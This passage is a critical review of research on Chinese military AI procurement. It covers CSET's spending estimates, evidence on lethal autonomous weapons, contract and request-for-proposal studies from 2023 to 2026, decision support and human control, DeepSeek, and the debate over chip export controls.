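"Harnessed Lightning" also gives a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. The upper figure comes from an earlier CSET analysis, which estimated that China spent no more than about $2.7 billion on defence-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". The lower figure is for equipment and the upper one is for research, so if both were correct, one would add them together rather than treat them as the ends of a range.

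From this range, "Harnessed Lightning" concludes that Chinese military spending on AI was probably on par with American spending. It cites estimates that the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese figure includes autonomy, because the search terms included words such as "unmanned" and more than a third of the contracts found are for vehicles. The comparable American total is therefore the sum of both estimates, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which is well above $1.6 billion.

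Leaving out autonomy on both sides brings the two countries' figures closer. Without the vehicles, 222 Chinese contracts remain, or 1.2 percent of the public awards. By the paper's method, that implies about $1 billion, which is within the American range for AI alone. The services' share implies $4.3 billion, which is within the American range for AI and autonomy combined. Both comparisons are uneven because the American figures include research and the Chinese ones cover only equipment. "Harnessed Lightning" calls such comparisons "inherently complicated", and its data are consistent with parity but cannot establish it.

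### Evidence on lethal autonomous weapons

CSET reports that some PLA officers had "serious reservations" about lethal autonomous weapons while laboratories linked to the military were working on technology that could be used in them. In 2021, after reports that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked people in Libya without human instructions, three PLA researchers wrote that fully autonomous weapons lacked moral responsibility and seriously challenged international humanitarian law. "Harnessed Lightning" says such views are not uncommon among officers.

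Other Chinese writers made the familiar argument that the speed of war would require full automation. "Harnessed Lightning" names Liu Peng, a professor at a PLA university, as one of the more optimistic, but the passage it quotes is milder than that. Liu wrote that most combat decision systems still had humans in the loop, and proposed adding machine learning so that humans and machines could correct each other's errors.

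The technical evidence mainly concerns automated target recognition, software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data. A state-run news outlet reported in 2020 that a laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology had made it a "lifelong pursuit" to give missiles a "super-powerful brain" for precise strikes. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that deep learning could make missiles more accurate. In some papers by PLA units and defence engineers, the software recognized targets more than 80 percent of the time.

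Autonomous weapons need target recognition software, as do many weapons that people control. The software can point out a tank to a drone operator or keep a missile on a ship that an officer has chosen. Militaries have used simpler versions since the 1970s. Many of the 2020 contracts for underwater target recognition went to universities and institutes whose work was still at an early stage. Neither these contracts nor the research papers show that the PLA had fielded a weapon that chose its own human targets.

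The officers' objections do not show that it had decided against one, either. An article criticizing a Turkish drone does not bind Chinese units, and "Harnessed Lightning" does not say whether any of the critics helped make weapons decisions.

Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude that the PLA "may yet develop" weapons that detect and attack people autonomously, which is as far as their evidence goes. A sentence earlier, they say the university's laboratory and the Shenyang Institute of Automation appear to be "key institutions driving LAWS development in China" (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems). But they had shown only that both worked on target recognition.

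In his Politico Magazine article, Fedasiuk instead emphasized that, judging by the public contracts, China did not appear focused on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch. Command and targeting software were the two least common uses, and most of these systems seemed designed to support human decisions. But secrecy alone could explain why such contracts are rare in public notices.

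Fedasiuk (2021) again drew a conclusion from the absence of contracts in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*. He argued that the PLA planned to attack American networks but had not shown how it would protect its own, since none of the contracts focused on resilient networks or secure data. The fibre-switching devices in his own data are an awkward exception, because they usually move traffic to a spare line when one fails. The data also include a system to warn of cyber threats.

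### Reception

CSET launched the report with a discussion between Fedasiuk and Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. CSET's newsletter *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* called the report one of the most detailed assessments of how the Chinese military was using AI in practice, and described the authors' use of an AI to check their work as funny.

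Journalists were most interested in the comparison of spending. The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* used the estimate to correct a much larger one from a 2018 speech, in which an American general said China would spend some $70 billion on AI by 2020. Nobody had ever substantiated that figure. The article also said that PLA units generally did not do their own buying and that state-owned enterprises approved most AI purchases. In fact, the services awarded 55 percent of the public AI contracts, although state-owned enterprises awarded most public contracts overall.

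The South China Morning Post's headline, *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, suggested a Chinese lead rather than parity, although the article gave the American figures for AI and autonomy separately, so a careful reader could have added them up. The article also reversed the study's finding on export controls. It reported that just 22 of the 273 suppliers were free of Commerce Department restrictions, but the study had found that only 22 were on any of the three American lists.

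"Harnessed Lightning" described the PLA's spending on AI as "likely on par" with the Pentagon's, but the title of *China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI* dropped the "likely". Later, Naval Technology's *The role of AI in the People's Liberation Army* put the PLA's combined yearly spending on AI research and procurement at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, without explaining that the lower figure was a minimum for equipment alone and the higher a maximum for research alone.

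## 2024 to 2026: doubts inside China, larger datasets and the military's requests

After *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET went back to Chinese journals to find out what Chinese experts thought was stopping the PLA from using AI well. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published in June 2024, Sam Bresnick read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of those came from PLA institutions, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities.

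### What Chinese experts worried about

Like Kania in 2017, many of the authors thought the PLA lacked data for training AI. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises are milder than real combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy added that the PLA still kept some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Other authors complained of poor sensors and communications links too slow to carry video from drones. Developers also lacked common technical standards, which made it hard to connect their systems. Some authors thought it impossible to test an autonomous weapon fully, because nobody can reproduce every situation that might arise in a war.

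Most of the authors believed that the United States was ahead, at a time when some American officials feared the opposite.

Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness in the PLA, because an author who criticizes it openly may suffer for it. This is reasonable, but some authors had other motives for pointing out weaknesses. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association, for example, wrote that Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, and argued that the state should fund the companies that develop sensors.

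The Chinese authors had strong doubts about trusting military AI. They shared the familiar fear of escalation, and also warned that people cannot see how a neural network reaches its conclusions and that commanders might rely on it too readily. Some feared that autonomous weapons would attack civilians or their own side's troops. Bresnick notes that these doubts contradict some American accounts of Chinese attitudes.

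The articles show that these worries exist in China, but they are a poor guide to how common the worries are. Bresnick found the articles by searching for AI together with terms such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", which favours authors who study the dangers. Most of these authors still wanted China to develop the technology, and Bresnick does not claim that they influence the PLA.

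There was also little public evidence that the PLA had put AI into service. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024), a researcher at CNAS, testified to a US congressional commission that none of China's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. Stokes added that software is harder to observe than drones because it does not show up in satellite images.

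Stokes expected the PLA to introduce AI into command in three stages. It would first use AI to disrupt an opponent's communications, then to control drones and plan battles, and only much later to make political and strategic decisions, because the Party insists on tight control, especially of nuclear weapons. Stokes could not tell whether the PLA's distrust of opaque software or its distrust of people would prove stronger. Kania had found the same two tendencies in 2017, and seven more years of research had not settled which was stronger.

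### Who won the contracts of 2023 and 2024

In September 2025 CSET published another study of contracts, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by Cole McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou. They collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

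They first searched for notices containing any of several hundred keywords. They then used a second list of keywords and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1-mini to classify each notice separately as related to AI or not, and a person decided when the two results differed. Their broad definition covers anything that "may involve" AI, as well as data processing and hardware that could run AI. The second list includes words as general as "data", "server" and "simulation".

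*Harnessed Lightning*, the 2021 study, found 343 AI contracts in eight months of 2020, and CSET counted 1,249 in the last eight months of 2024. Buying may well have grown a great deal, but comparing the two counts is a risky way to measure that growth. The later count used a wider definition and more keywords, which would have produced a larger number even if buying had not grown.

The growth within the new data is more reliable. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent. The study gives 16 percent, which is roughly the increase divided by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 one. The total value rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. CSET concludes that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI procurement, but the PLA may also have published a larger share of its awards in 2024. CSET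 could not compare the first four months of the two years because some notices from early 2023 were missing.

The contracts went to 1,560 winners. CSET looked closely at the 338 that won at least two and divided them into three groups. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that does not report state ownership on its website.

| Repeat winners | Number | Contracts | Total of stated prices | Average price |
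|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

(The figure of 410 follows from the average price and from the share of state enterprises' contracts that had no price.)

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises earned more than twice as much from theirs. CETC alone won 90 contracts. One of its institutes received $5.1 million for a data system, about 30 times the average price of a nontraditional vendor's contract.

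However, the state enterprises' lead in contract value is certain only among repeat winners. The three groups' contracts total $387.1 million. The other $148.4 million went to organizations that won only one contract, which CSET did not classify. If nontraditional vendors had won all of it, their total would be about $249 million, slightly more than the state enterprises'. That is unlikely, because some of the single winners must have been universities or state companies, but the true gap is probably smaller than the one in the table.

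Nontraditional vendors make up 72 percent of the repeat winners, while in 2021 CSET classed 61 percent of suppliers as private. The difference does not show that private firms' share grew, because the 2021 figure covers every supplier, including those that won a single contract. CSET also investigated who owned those suppliers, whereas the new study relied mainly on what companies reported about themselves. The new study also credits a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, so ten institutes owned by CETC would count as one state enterprise, which raises the other groups' percentages.

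Two vendors show how loose the "nontraditional" category is. iFlytek Digital, the most successful with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives backed its new owners. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete military drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known sales of a finished weapon system by a company outside the state sector. But a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Tengden, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. CSET acknowledges that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

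CSET also found that nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, while state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. CSET thinks this challenges the belief that state enterprises face little competition, at least for the contracts in its data.

These rates prove very little. A notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, so many failed bids go unrecorded. If a small company bid for ten contracts, won two and finished fourth or lower in the other eight, the notices would show it winning every contract it bid for. The comparison also covers only organizations that had won at least twice, which excludes the 2,229 bidders that never won. If small private companies failed more often than state enterprises, most of their failures would be missing from the figures.

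The contracts won by research institutions matter to American universities that work with Chinese partners. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks universities' links to the Chinese military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it rated 14 as "medium" or "low" risk and did not list eight. East China Normal University, which the institute rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate.

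The study contains almost nothing new about the EDD. It ranks suppliers but not buyers, so it cannot show whether the EDD, the services or the academies drove the increase.

### What the PLA asked for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, which CSET published in February 2026, Probasco and colleagues turned from contract awards to requests for proposals. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, translated them with GPT-4.1-mini, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots and vehicles for later papers.

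Most of the requests had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was testing many cheap prototypes and expected some to fail. The deadlines fit this reading, but they would also fit routine purchases of software that a supplier already had. Many requests also excluded companies less than three years old, which is odd if the PLA was looking for new ideas.

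In many requests, the PLA wanted to combine data from different sensors to track ships, or to recognize submarines from sonar signals. Others were for tracking satellites, defending and attacking computer networks, and making or detecting deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio). A large group were for cameras and facial recognition to guard bases. Probasco and colleagues see a particular effort by the PLA to offset American strengths at sea and in space.

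The researchers acknowledge that some of this rests on generous interpretation. The requests about satellites were short, and "algorithm" in them might mean AI or only the ordinary mathematics of orbits. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects. Many requests about networks did not mention AI. The researchers usually included doubtful cases, which makes sense in a survey of what the PLA might be doing but also makes its use of AI look more widespread.

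They did not count the requests by use, because many covered several tasks and others were too vague to classify. This is defensible, given the problems with the categories in *Harnessed Lightning*. But readers cannot tell whether "numerous" requests on a subject means twenty or five hundred, or whether interest in it grew between 2023 and 2024.

The study also doesn't cite individual requests, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues considered them sensitive. Readers with questions are asked to contact the researchers. Nobody else can easily check a translation or find out whether a striking phrase comes from a typical request or an unusual one. CSET had released the notices behind *Harnessed Lightning*, and the 2025 award study at least prints the Chinese titles of many contracts, so the most detailed of the three studies is the hardest to verify. Researchers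 who want to repeat this work will need to save such documents while they are still online.

Probasco and colleagues also state that they have no information on how well the requested systems performed and cannot tell how far the PLA has adopted them. They were less careful a few weeks later in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article based on the same kind of documents. They wrote that "our analysis shows that the PLA is delivering", and gave as an example that it was developing swarms of drones that could coordinate attacks. Procurement requests cannot show that the PLA is delivering, and they are only weak evidence that it is developing such swarms, because they show only that it has asked for them.

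### Decision support and human control

Many armed forces are buying decision support systems, which gather information and suggest options to a commander, who still decides. The PLA asked for systems to help find and track targets, coordinate different forces and plan operations. One was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were to read news and social media from around the world and predict political tensions or unrest. Stokes had expected the PLA to hesitate over using AI for strategic decisions. By 2024 it was already asking for tools to inform them, though a tool that summarizes the news is still far from one that decides how to respond.

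Probasco and colleagues think these systems especially appeal to the PLA because its leaders doubt their officers' judgment. This explanation comes from earlier research on the PLA, not from the requests, which seldom include the buyer's reasons.

If the PLA is buying decision-support software because it doubts its officers' judgment, that motive weakens the human control the software is supposed to preserve. An officer is a useful check on a machine only if the officer can recognize a bad suggestion and is willing to reject it. An army that doubts its officers has less reason to let them overrule the software. The officers may also find it safer to follow the system, since they could be blamed for ignoring advice that turned out to be right. A person would still approve each decision, so the PLA could truthfully say that humans remained in control. Kania's argument from speed also implies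 weaker human control, but this problem would exist even if a commander had days to decide.

*China's AI Arsenal* contrasts China with the United States, where policy requires experienced personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like Kania's work, it compares American policy with a guess about Chinese practice. American officers can also defer too much to software.

Other evidence suggests that the PLA may use these systems less than it hopes to. Bresnick, in a commentary for CEPA, a Washington research organization, pointed out that the PLA's centralized decision-making might prevent it from making good use of decision support. Better options are of little value to a battalion commander who has to wait for orders anyway. The PLA is also officially committed to human command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, writes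 that the military's newspaper has promised this for years, but that the PLA may no longer be able to keep the promise.

### DeepSeek and the argument over chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivalled the best American ones and that anyone could download. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters found a dozen such tenders but could not verify all those Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld.

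Jamestown also read Chinese military research on the models. Some authors praised the models for needing less computing power, but others found that DeepSeek's smaller V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They also feared that commanders would lose oversight of decisions whose reasoning they could not follow. The writers Bresnick studied had raised much the same objection before these models existed.

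Meanwhile, American policymakers were debating whether to let China buy more advanced chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. McFaul and Bresnick responded in April 2026 with *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which used evidence from procurement documents, some from that year.

Their argument has two parts, the first of which concerns models. China's best models come from commercial companies, several of which trained them on American chips, and the PLA asks for those models. In one request from August 2025, it sought a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. McFaul and Bresnick reason that if chip controls slow the companies down, they will eventually slow the PLA too.

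The second part is about chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow China to buy, for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. A year earlier, a unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer with export-controlled Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that it does not need them. The documents show that some military buyers wanted them anyway. But McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many requests require Chinese technology, and that they cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses. Jamestown's evidence also gives Huang some support, since one of the largest contracts it found went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose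 computers run mainly on Huawei's processors.

The argument about models is the stronger of the two, because the general quality of Chinese AI matters more than a few chips in a laboratory. But the PLA can keep using any model it has already downloaded, and tasks such as translation do not need the newest one, so controls would mainly affect the more demanding uses. The documents also do not show how much controls would slow the PLA, which one would need to know to weigh the benefit against the cost to American companies.

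The requests for H100s show that the PLA values these chips, but also that its laboratories expected to find a seller despite the ban. According to CSET's *Reports* page, the September 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips* warns that large-scale smuggling undermines the controls. Better enforcement may therefore matter more than new restrictions.

Chip controls also do not prevent distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Distilling an American model requires access to the model but not to American chips. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents showing that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems.

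In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives used procurement records to argue for wider limits on Chinese AI models in federal contracts and critical infrastructure. The committees cited plans for a training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to the ChinaTechNews article *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). McFaul and Bresnick had quoted the same two phrases in April from a notice that a military unit in Anhui published in March 2025. The committees may well have cited the same notice, in which case their report does not independently confirm CSET's finding.
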